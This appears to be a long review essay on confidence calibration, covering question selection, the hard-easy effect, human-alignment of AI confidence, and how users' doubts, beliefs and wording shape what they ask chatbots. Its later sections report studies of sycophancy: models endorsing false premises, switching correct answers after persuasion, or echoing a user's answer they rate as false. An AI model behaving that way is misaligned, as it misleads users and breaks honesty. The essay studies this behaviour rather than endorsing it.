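Griffin and Tversky objected in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that the random city questions could have produced better calibration just because they were easier. The students had got 72% of them right, but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions. People are generally more overconfident on harder sets of questions, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier ones. The language models that guessed ages at death in Michael and colleagues' study also showed the hard-easy effect.

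Griffin and Tversky explained overconfidence by arguing that people focus on the strength of evidence and pay too little attention to its weight. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where strength is how warm the letter is and weight is how credible its writer is. People are overconfident when the evidence is strong but deserves little weight, and underconfident when it is modest but reliable. In one experiment, people predicted how they and someone they had just met would behave in a series of games. They were clearly overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. In the final report on the same project, Tversky (1992) adds that the theory can explain the effect of difficulty if hard questions often give people a strong impression based on poor evidence.

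The two theories make different predictions about hard questions drawn at random. If overconfidence comes from relying too much on strong impressions, people should be overconfident about any hard topic. If it comes from how quiz writers select questions, people should be calibrated on random questions, even hard ones, provided they know the subject well enough to have learned which cues to trust.

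Both sides had evidence for their prediction. Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare US states and found them overconfident overall. People were right 68% of the time about population, 51% about voting rates and 49% about education. Gigerenzer and colleagues cited a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, in which people found predicting basketball games harder than answering general-knowledge questions but were less overconfident about the games. Nobody can pick upcoming games for their surprising results, so this reversal of the hard-easy effect is what the theory of selected questions predicts.

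### A review of 130 samples

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected results from 130 separate samples available by June 1998. They included only two-option general-knowledge questions with a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, and left out studies in which an experimental treatment had changed the results. They counted a sample as representative only if the researchers said they had drawn its questions at random from a defined natural set. They counted all other samples as selected, including those whose researchers didn't explain how they chose the questions. Some of these may have been close to random, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

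| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |
| Average size of the error, ignoring its direction (points) | 10 | 3 |

Mean confidence was the same in both groups, so the difference in overconfidence came entirely from accuracy. The last row shows that the small average for the representative samples did not come from large errors cancelling out.

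To answer Griffin and Tversky, Juslin and colleagues then compared selected and representative samples of equal difficulty. They matched the 12 representative samples with an accuracy below 70% with 29 selected samples of the same accuracy to two decimal places. Average accuracy was 65% in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 points in the selected samples and 5 points in the representative ones, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each.

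Difficulty therefore explains part of the original difference but not all of it. Matching on difficulty removes some of the effect of selection, because quiz writers who pick questions that people get wrong make the quiz harder. But selection doesn't explain the 5 points of overconfidence on random questions. The studies also differed in many other ways, and only 12 samples used representative questions.

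The choice of questions affects hindsight bias as well as confidence. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe after the fact that one knew the answer all along. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which Winman told people the right answers and asked which option they would have chosen. On selected questions, 14 out of 20 people claimed more right answers than they had got without being told the answers, compared with 3 out of 20 on random questions.

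### Statistical artefacts in the hard-easy effect

Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers measure confidence and accuracy. One cause is that the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%. People who are really 50% sure can only err upwards, and people who are certain can only err downwards, so small errors in using the scale look like overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. When accuracy is about 50%, as it was for Griffin and Tversky's questions on voting and education, average confidence can hardly fall below it.

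Another cause of the hard-easy effect, called linear dependency, is that accuracy is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a group that has bad luck on a test gets a lower accuracy and a higher overconfidence. Suppose four groups are all 75% confident and would all be right 75% of the time in the long run. On one short test, two of them happen to get 80% and the other two 70%. The test seems harder for the groups that got 70%, and they look 5 points overconfident, while the others look 5 points underconfident. The results show a hard-easy effect even though none of the groups is biased.

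Regression to the mean adds to the pattern. Confidence and accuracy are only loosely related, so a topic with unusually low accuracy tends to have confidence closer to the average. This is partly measurement error and partly a real effect, since people may consistently be too sure about some topics. Juslin and colleagues doubt that a biased search of memory could explain even the real part, because people would have to search mainly for evidence in favour of their answer on hard topics and switch to searching for evidence against it on easy ones.

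Juslin and colleagues corrected the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory for the first two causes. They estimated the effect of the scale's ends with a model of random error in people's responses. To remove the linear dependency, they split each sample's questions in two and measured accuracy on one part and overconfidence on the other. Before the corrections, a 10-point fall in accuracy went with a 6.3-point rise in overconfidence. With both corrections, the rise was 2 points and no longer statistically significant. But the margin of error included a rise of almost 5 points, and Juslin and colleagues warn that errors in the two corrections could add up.

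Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later went further and worked out mathematically when the effect must appear. Let d be a person's accuracy on a test and f the person's mean confidence. The hard-easy effect means that d and overconfidence, f − d, move in opposite directions from test to test, so their covariance is negative. This covariance is

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

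The correlation between overconfidence and accuracy across tests is always negative if accuracy varies more than confidence does, which is nearly always the case. Accuracy varies more by chance because it is an average of ones and zeros, while confidence is an average of less extreme numbers. Merkle shows that this negative correlation, known as the hard-easy effect, appears both in people who ignore the questions and in people who are perfectly calibrated on every question. Finding the effect is therefore not evidence for Griffin and Tversky's theory or any other theory of how people form their confidence.

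The same argument weakens part of Gigerenzer and colleagues' case. They had counted the basketball study and a few similar reversals as support, but Merkle points out that two tests are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Merkle proved the direction of the effect, but not its size. For perfectly calibrated people, the effect comes only from luck and shrinks as tests get longer, so a large effect on a long test still needs an explanation. Luck can't explain the results of Michael and colleagues either, because they used true probabilities instead of accuracy on a short test. Scale ends and linear dependency also don't easily explain the 5-point difference in the matched samples, because these artefacts depend on a sample's accuracy, and the matched samples had the same accuracy.

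### From quiz writers to users

If the selected and representative questions in the review by Juslin and colleagues had come from the same pool, the difference in accuracy would correspond to an ask ratio of about 1.4. Juslin and colleagues think that most researchers favoured misleading questions by accident, because surprising facts come to mind easily when writing a quiz. Users who ask an AI model about surprising claims could have the same effect on its calibration.

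A random sample is representative only of the set it comes from. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that 50 quiz questions can be typical of quizzes without being typical of German cities. Similarly, a random sample of facts about German cities may be a poor guide to what users ask about them, so an evaluator who wants to know about calibration on live user queries has to sample those queries.

Brunswik did something similar for perception in 1944. According to Dhami and colleagues, an experimenter followed a student through her daily life for four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her own activities therefore determined which objects she judged. From 180 such estimates, Brunswik could tell how well she judged the sizes of things she actually looked at, but he did not measure her confidence.

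A quiz writer knows the answer and can see that it is surprising, but most users ask because they don't know, so they can't deliberately pick questions a model gets wrong, as developers do when they build challenge sets from earlier models' failures. Users' choices can still be linked to errors, as in the example of the closed bridge, but the link may be weaker than it is for quiz writers, or reversed. Evidence about quiz writers therefore can't show whether the ask ratio in live traffic is above or below 1.

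AI models also differ from the students. Gigerenzer and colleagues expected good calibration on random questions only from people with relevant experience, and the students had lived among German cities for years and learned which cues to trust. A language model learns from text, and its developers then train it further for other purposes, so there may be no natural set of questions on which its confidence matches its accuracy.

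The size of the effect can't be used to predict how overconfident a chatbot will be either. The 9 points of overconfidence in the review come from questions with two options, where a guess is right half the time and nobody can state less than 50% confidence. Many questions to chatbots have no fixed options, and a model's accuracy on them can fall far below 50%, so its overconfidence can be much larger.

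## Asking about what one doubts

People usually consult an AI model when they are unsure of the answer, and their uncertainty can be evidence about whether the model will be right. A user may have noticed something that isn't in the prompt, or the subject may be so obscure that people and models both know little about it.

### Doubt as information the model lacks

Suppose a model would answer each of 100 questions with 80% confidence and get 80 right. Users already feel sure of their answers to 60 of the questions, so they ask the model only the 40 they are unsure about.

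| | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users are sure | 60 | 56 | 93% | 80% |
| Users are in doubt | 40 | 24 | 60% | 80% |
| All questions | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions, but if users consult it only when they are in doubt, it is right 60% of the time and 20 points overconfident on the questions they ask. Users ask 16 of the 20 questions the model gets wrong and only 24 of the 80 it gets right, so the ask ratio is about 2.7. The same arithmetic applies if users see all 100 answers and doubt 40, so an evaluator who collected only the doubted answers would find 60% of them right.

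Doubt has this effect only if it helps predict whether the model is right, beyond what the model's own confidence already predicts. If users only tend to doubt the questions on which the model has low confidence, the calibration curve doesn't change.

### How calibrated confidence can mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez studied a related problem, in which a person with her own opinion gets a second one from a calibrated classifier. For example, a doctor may be deciding whether to give a treatment, and the classifier estimates from the patient's records how likely it is to help. The doctor has also examined the patient, so she already has her own confidence that it will help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call her rational if higher confidence, hers or the classifier's, never makes her less willing to treat. A rational doctor who would treat a patient when both are 70% confident would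 also do so when both are 80% confident.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such a doctor sometimes can't make the best decisions, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the treatment helps more often when she is more confident. The smallest example in their proof has six equally common combinations of the two confidences. If the chance that the treatment helps is either 20% or 80%, the example looks like this:

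| Doctor's confidence | Classifier says 40% | Classifier says 50% | Classifier says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each column averages to the classifier's figure, so the classifier is calibrated. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the treatment helps 20% of the patients about whom she has low confidence, 50% of those with medium and 60% of those with high. But when the classifier predicts 50%, the treatment helps most of her medium-confidence patients and few of her high-confidence ones.

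If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the patients in the three cells marked 80%, which gives the right decision 80% of the time. A doctor who is rational in the paper's sense gets at most 70% right, because she can't treat the medium-confidence patients in the middle column while refusing to treat the high-confidence ones. That is still better than the 60% that she or the classifier would each get right alone.

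In the theorem, "rational" describes only people who see two confidence figures and assume that higher is better. A doctor who knew the whole table would follow it instead, and that would be reasonable too. The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not that they are common. The problem can arise even if the classifier gives the true chance based on everything in the records, because the doctor's confidence also depends on things outside them. The model in the harbour bridge example had the same limitation.

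### Human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a classifier human-aligned if its confidence and the person's never conflict in this way. Let Y = 1 mean that the treatment helps, h the doctor's confidence and b the classifier's. Alignment is perfect if

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

If the treatment is at least as likely to help when one confidence is higher and the other is no lower, then some rational policy is also the best policy. The chance that it helps may sometimes fall where it should rise or stay level. If it never falls by more than α, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best rational policy loses at most 2.5α compared with the best policy. Reversals of up to 2 percentage points would therefore lower accuracy by at most 5 points.

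One way to achieve alignment is to multicalibrate the classifier with respect to the doctor's confidence, that is, to calibrate it separately at each level of confidence. Among patients the classifier rates at 70%, the treatment then helps 70% of those for whom the doctor's confidence is low and 70% of those for whom it is high. The chance that the treatment helps equals b whatever h is, so it can't fall when either figure rises. In the table, the classifier would show 20% or 80% for each patient instead of an average. The classifier needs the doctor's confidence as an input, so the doctor must state it before seeing the classifier's figure.

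Alignment requires less than multicalibration because it concerns only the order of the chances. The model in the example of the doubted answers is aligned with its users, since it is right more often when they are sure than when they are in doubt. But it is still 20 points overconfident whenever they consult it. Users could learn to discount its 80%, but the figure itself would be right only if the model gave 60% to users in doubt and 93% to users who are sure.

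### Tests with real decisions

To test the theory, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used existing records of 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. The four tasks were dating a painting, spotting sarcasm in an online comment, naming the city in a photo and guessing from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants stated their confidence, saw the AI's confidence and could then revise their own.

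On average, people reacted as the theory assumes. The higher the AI's figure, the more they raised their own, however confident they had been at first. The city photo task had only one violation of alignment, the painting and sarcasm tasks had more, and the census task was the worst. The city photo task was also the only one in which people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. On the paintings, advice raised people's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.82, but the AI alone reached 0.87. On the census task, people with advice and the AI alone both reached 0.80.

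Expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal the problem with the census task. The task's ECE was 0.109, not much higher than the 0.084 for the paintings, but its average alignment error was 20 times as large. The four tasks differ in many other ways, though, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez warn that they can't tell from their data whether better alignment would improve decisions on any one task.

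To find out, they later ran an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red, as a percentage, and could change the guess. Each right guess won a point worth 12 pence, and each wrong one lost a point.

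The AI was calibrated by design. Among the piles given the same percentage, half had a higher percentage of red cards and half had a lower one, by the same amount. The researchers controlled alignment through the cards that players saw. One group got misleading samples, with too many black cards from the redder piles and too many red cards from the blacker ones. A second group got samples that exaggerated the difference between the piles, and a third got random samples. A fourth group got misleading samples like the first group's, but the AI's percentages were multicalibrated to the players' confidence. Each group had about 100 players, and the other 302 participants provided the data for the multicalibration.

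The preprint, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), also gives the AI's ECE in each group:

| Cards that players saw | Largest alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Misleading, with multicalibrated AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.055 |

Of the three groups with the original AI, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest ECE. A developer who looked only at ECE would have picked the least helpful of the three settings.

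The researchers measured how often a player's final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess was wrong, this rate was at least 15 percentage points higher with exaggerated or random cards than with misleading ones. When the first guess was right, the rate was 1 or 2 points lower. Multicalibration raised the rate by about 2 points in both cases, but the evidence was strong only for players whose first guess was right.

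The 2-point effect is the better guide to what a developer could gain, because only the AI's percentages changed in the multicalibration test. The groups that differed by 15 points had seen different cards, so part of that difference may come from the players' own evidence. But the multicalibration correction removed only two fifths of the largest alignment error, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer correction to help more.

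Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a person who repeatedly makes the same kind of yes-or-no decision. With four levels of her own confidence and ten of the AI's, she would have to learn what to do in 40 situations. If the AI is aligned with her, she has to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of her confidence. She decides yes if the AI's confidence in a positive outcome is above the threshold, and no otherwise. In simulations based on the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that looked for thresholds learned faster than one that treated every situation separately, except on the census task. But the analysis assumes that the person always finds out what the right decision was, and someone who asks a chatbot because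 they don't know the answer may never find out.

### When people decide to ask

In those experiments, participants saw the AI's confidence in every case, whereas chatbot users first have to decide whether to ask. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) explain in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people with AI help can outperform both unaided people and the AI alone only if they recognise when the AI is useful.

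People ask more when they are unsure of themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, with optional advice from GPT-4. They requested advice for 81% of the events, and were more likely to request it when they had little confidence in their own planning or more confidence in the AI. The study did not compare the quality of the advice between events where people asked and events where they didn't, so it doesn't show that the AI is weaker on the questions that doubt leads people to ask.

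The people who asked for advice may also have been worse at noticing mistakes. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each AI plan. People who requested advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who declined advice. Participants chose whether to ask, so this difference may reflect who asked as well as the effect of the advice.

People are somewhat more likely to ask when a task is harder. In the first of three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues gave people short tasks in an easier or a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. People used a chatbot for 57% of the harder versions and 38% of the easier ones. If they choose only by this kind of difficulty, the ask ratio can't exceed 57 ÷ 38, or 1.5, even if the model makes all its mistakes on the harder versions.

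Habit also seems to matter. In another study, Yu and colleagues told some participants to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone. When both groups could then choose whether to use AI on easy tasks, those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, and those who had started alone used it 27.7% of the time. The more people ask out of habit, the less one can infer from their questions about what they doubt.

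People also keep asking when the AI is nearly always wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, chosen because online texts rarely mention them. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost every question wrong. In one experiment, participants who could consult it did so on an average of 5.44 of the six questions. When each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, the average was still 4.93.

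When no money was at stake, participants with access to the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, while those without it got 27.5%. Access also made people's calibration worse. In the experiment that measured confidence, again with no money at stake, people without AI were about 30% confident and 28% right, while those with AI were about 76% confident and 10% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions to make the model fail, so their results can't show how often people's doubts coincide with a model's errors in ordinary use. They do show that the two can coincide because the user and the model lack the answer for related reasons. Few people remember the colour of the turtle, and few texts record it. The results also show that users can't be relied on to stop asking about things a model handles poorly.

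One reason may be that people judge a model by human standards of difficulty. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed on an "easy" task than after it failed on a hard one. But a model can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine two models that always get arithmetic right. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user trusts the first model only with arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. After seeing the second do multivariable calculus, the user trusts it with all three subjects. If the user asks about each equally often, a third of the answers are wrong, even though the second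 model can do everything the first can.

In this example people ask because they trust the model, not because they doubt their own answer. If their trust were well placed, they would mostly ask questions that the model gets right, and the ask ratio would be below 1. Vafa and colleagues studied how people form such trust by collecting 18,972 judgements in which people saw a model's answer to one question and estimated how likely it was to get another right. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose for them. Those models are now old, and the finding is about accuracy, not calibration.

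### Doubting what the model knows

People also doubt many things that a model knows well. In the example with 100 questions, suppose the model is right on 36 of the 40 that users doubt and on 44 of the 60 they feel sure about. It is still right on 80 of the 100, but it is right on 90% of the questions it receives, so its 80% confidence is 10 points too low. The ask ratio is about 0.44. If users' doubts were unrelated to the model's errors, the model would be right on 32 of the 40, and its 80% confidence would be accurate.

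The favourable case is plausible when people don't know something that is often written down. Someone who doubts that Rome is farther north than New York may ask a model whose training data includes the latitudes of both cities many times. A quiz question that misleads people can therefore be easy for a model.

Other questions are so easy that selection hardly matters. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, some participants used a chatbot to add 27 and 56 or to name the colour made by mixing black and white. Current models rarely get such questions wrong, so even a high ask ratio would barely lower their accuracy.

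The ask ratio also depends on the model. When Marcoccia and colleagues gave their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. If the same people had the same doubts and asked the same questions, their doubts would be a much weaker sign of error with these models than with Step 3.5 Flash. An ask ratio measured for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, even if users don't change.

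## Asking for confirmation

Many people who consult a model already have an answer in mind. Someone who believes coffee is healthy might ask about its benefits and never its risks, or ask why it is so good for the heart. Such beliefs can affect calibration by changing both the pool of questions and their wording. A model may change its answer or its confidence when the wording suggests what the user expects. Developers can measure the effect of wording by rewriting the questions in a test set, but to measure the effect on the pool they need to know what people with different beliefs ask.

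### How beliefs shape questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, such as nuclear energy and future petrol prices, and then wrote a search term to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other, and these tended to match what the person already believed. The correlations between beliefs and search terms were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24, but reached 0.34 in a study where people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

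Only 8% of the people in the food study said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, and without them the correlation was still 0.31. Most people who ask one-sided questions therefore seem to want information. Before searching, half the participants in another study had to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the effect of the search term.

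One-sided questions matter more if the answers lean the same way. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to see ChatGPT 3.5's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers also mentioned the opposing view.

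A company can reduce this effect without changing what users ask. In another study, 793 people wrote their own queries about age and mental ability. Researchers told one chatbot to give the most relevant answer and another to give a balanced one. The balanced chatbot left people with more positive beliefs about ageing, and they found its answers just as useful and relevant. Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4, sometimes rewrote queries itself, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it did this inconsistently, and one-sided queries about caffeine still shifted people's beliefs.

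These studies measured beliefs, not whether the answers were right. As with doubt, choosing questions based on belief makes a model overconfident only if its answers at the same confidence are less reliable on the questions believers ask. This could happen if believers ask about false claims in words that mostly lead to unreliable sources.

### Searching for a claim in its own words

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on people who search online to check the news. American participants rated popular articles as true or false, and professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles, by 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points in the first four and 10.7 in the fifth. In the second experiment, people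 rated an article both before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched the other way.

The fifth experiment recorded what people typed into Google. About 9% of the queries were copies of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. One misleading article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, but searches with "famine" alone never did.

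People with less internet experience were more likely to copy the headline or address. People whose politics matched the article's were slightly more likely to see unreliable sites, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that searching had the opposite effect. After 104 people searched online, their average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone can't explain the disagreement, because one of Aslett and colleagues' experiments was also about COVID-19.

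Neither study tested chatbots, but a chatbot that searches the web with the user's own words could find the same unreliable pages. It would then have worse evidence for a question that repeats a false claim than for a neutral one.

### People who choose to see fact-checks

Participants in those experiments searched because researchers asked them to. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues compared people who had to see AI fact-checks with people who could choose whether to see them (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdict on every headline, some could click to see the verdict, and some saw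 fact-checks by humans.

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. It labeled three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and gave uncertain answers about the other 13. The researchers measured how well people told true headlines from false ones by subtracting the share of false headlines they believed from the share of true headlines they believed. Compulsory AI fact-checks lowered this difference by 4.5 percentage points and optional ones by 0.3 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, although the researchers collected those results a year later.

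People who chose to see a fact-check responded very differently from people who declined:

| Headlines | Belief with compulsory fact-checks, compared with none | Belief among those who opted in, compared with those who declined |
|---|---|---|
| True, but ChatGPT said false | −13 points | −17 points |
| False, and ChatGPT was unsure | +9 points | +28 points |
| False, and ChatGPT said false | No significant change reported | +29 points |

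When the researchers assigned compulsory fact-checks at random, telling people a headline was false didn't make them believe it. The last row might suggest otherwise, but DeVerna and colleagues warn that the right-hand column doesn't measure the effect of fact-checks, because participants chose when to look. Some may have already believed a headline and wanted to confirm it.

The two columns also compare different people. About half of the participants who had a choice opened nearly every fact-check, 36.7 out of 40 on average, and the rest opened only 7.5, so about 84% of the opened fact-checks came from the frequent users and about 90% of the unopened ones from the others. The right-hand column therefore mostly compares people who like to consult an AI with people who don't.

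The same problem affects records of live use, which contain only the questions of people who chose to ask. In this experiment, people opened fact-checks about equally often for true and false headlines, so their choices did not noticeably change the base rate of true headlines. A change could have greatly affected ChatGPT's overall accuracy, since it was right about 90% of the false headlines and only 15% of the true ones.

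### One fact in several wordings

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how wording affects accuracy. It put about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge to models, wording each in five ways. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile (it is west). The table describes the five wordings of this claim and gives two models' accuracy on all the false claims. Both models reasoned before answering.

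| Wording | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: is the Sphinx east of the Nile? | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Leading: the user has heard that it is and wants to know more | 71.1% | 79.2% |
| False premise: the user calls it widely accepted and wants evidence | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| False premise: the user wants help with an article confirming it | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| False premise: the user demands a report confirming it | 63.3% | 58.8% |

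An answer counts as accurate here if it disagrees with the false claim. On true claims, models that go along with the user become more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on them rose from 80.3% with the neutral wording to 91.4% with the demand for a report. The overall effect of wording therefore depends on how many of the users' claims are true. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results imply:

| Claims that users ask about | Accuracy, neutral wording | Accuracy, demand for a report |
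|---|---|---|
| 80% true | 81% | 85% |
| Half true | 82% | 75% |
| 80% false | 83% | 65% |

If the model were 82% confident throughout, it would be close to calibrated on neutrally worded questions, whatever the mix of true and false claims. When users demanded a report, it would be about 3 points underconfident if most claims were true and 17 points overconfident if most were false. People who mainly ask about false claims they believe would combine the two effects of belief, and a neutrally worded test set would not reveal either effect.

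Demanding a report is the least natural way to test what a model would tell someone who wants information, because it is partly a writing task. A model might write the report even though it would reject the claim if asked directly. It is easier to interpret the drop from the neutral to the leading wording, which was 8 points for GPT-5 Mini and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model wrote most of the queries, so real users may word theirs differently.

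Sathyanathan and colleagues read the written reasoning behind 240 answers in which two smaller models supported false claims, though they did not measure confidence. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of these cases, yet it often led to a confident conclusion. When models reasoned first, they gave fewer neutral answers and were somewhat more accurate overall, but their wrong answers were more likely to reinforce a false belief.

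### Suggested answers and confidence

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, added suggested answers to questions and measured how this changed the models' accuracy and confidence. In one task, four models predicted how a conversation would end, for example whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. Accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points when every suggestion was wrong and rose by 18 to 42 points when every suggestion was right.

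Confidence held up better, with the Brier score improving or staying about the same when users made suggestions. But the researchers had refitted a correction to the model's confidence for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. Their result therefore shows what a developer could achieve by learning how often users' suggestions are right, not how a model's original confidence would perform.

They also proposed a correction that takes into account whether the user suggested an answer and how sure the user claimed to be. On question answering, when all the suggestions were right, confidence corrected this way explained 13% of the variation in whether answers were right, compared with 2% for the standard correction. When all the suggestions were wrong, the figures were 7.3% and 6.5%.

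Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured calibration directly before and after a user tried to change a model's mind. Three small models first answered trivia questions and then received a persuasive message. The ECE rose for both token probabilities and stated confidence:

| Model | Token probability, before → after | Stated confidence, before → after |
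|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 26.4 points | 22.0 → 41.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 → 33.4 points | 43.6 → 58.2 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2 → 15.5 points | 26.4 → 30.9 points |

Llama 3.1 8B changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On average across three question sets, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. The team then trained a small network to estimate confidence from the models' internal states, including in conversations with persuasive messages. This reduced the ECE after persuasion to between 2 and 9 points on the trivia questions. A developer can therefore calibrate a model for users who push back, at least when the developer has examples of how they do it.

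In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated what a user suggests from the user's attitude. Some follow-up messages asked the model to answer again, some agreed with it, and others supplied a right or wrong answer. Models changed their answers mostly when the message contained a specific alternative. Supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as agreeing or asking again. Adding "you are wrong" to a suggested answer made little difference, though a bare challenge could make a model abandon a right answer. The user's certainty may still matter. Sicilia and colleagues had users say they were about 20% or 80% sure of their suggestion, and found that this stated certainty strongly influenced the effects of sycophancy.

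The effect of a user message also depends on how confidence is measured. In Tran's conversations, a single user message lowered the ECE of stated confidence, raised that of token probabilities, and left almost unchanged that of the probability the model gave when asked whether its own answer was true. Zhang and colleagues had found that stated confidence became worse calibrated, including in a model that Tran also tested. The results may differ because all of Zhang and colleagues' messages were attempts at persuasion, while Tran also used agreement and correct answers.

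When Tran's wrong suggestions led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, the third signal did fall, by an average of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model repeated the user's answer but rated it as probably false. A chatbot that ran this check could warn the user, although Tran computed the signal for only one small model and 200 questions.

Models may be most suggestible on questions they know least about. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's total confidence across ten possible answers was higher on questions it got wrong than on questions it got right. If leading questions raise confidence mainly where a model is wrong, they will make it more overconfident.

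But a suggestion from the user does not always harm calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models judged multiple-choice answers that came either from the user or from the model itself. They were better calibrated about the user's answers because they were too confident in their own. The method with the smallest gap still showed an average difference in ECE of 9.8 points.

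*BASIL* (2025) also argues that a user's belief can be evidence, so a model that changes its confidence in response isn't necessarily sycophantic. Suppose a model gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3. If users are three times as likely to suggest such a claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds become even, and the model should raise its confidence to 50%. If they are equally likely to suggest it whether it is true or false, the model should stay at 25%. A developer can't tell which response is right without knowing how reliable the users are.

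### False premises in real questions

A question can also contain a false premise, as in "Why did the Egyptians build the Sphinx east of the Nile?" Any direct answer is wrong, however plausible the reason, so the only right response is to correct the premise.

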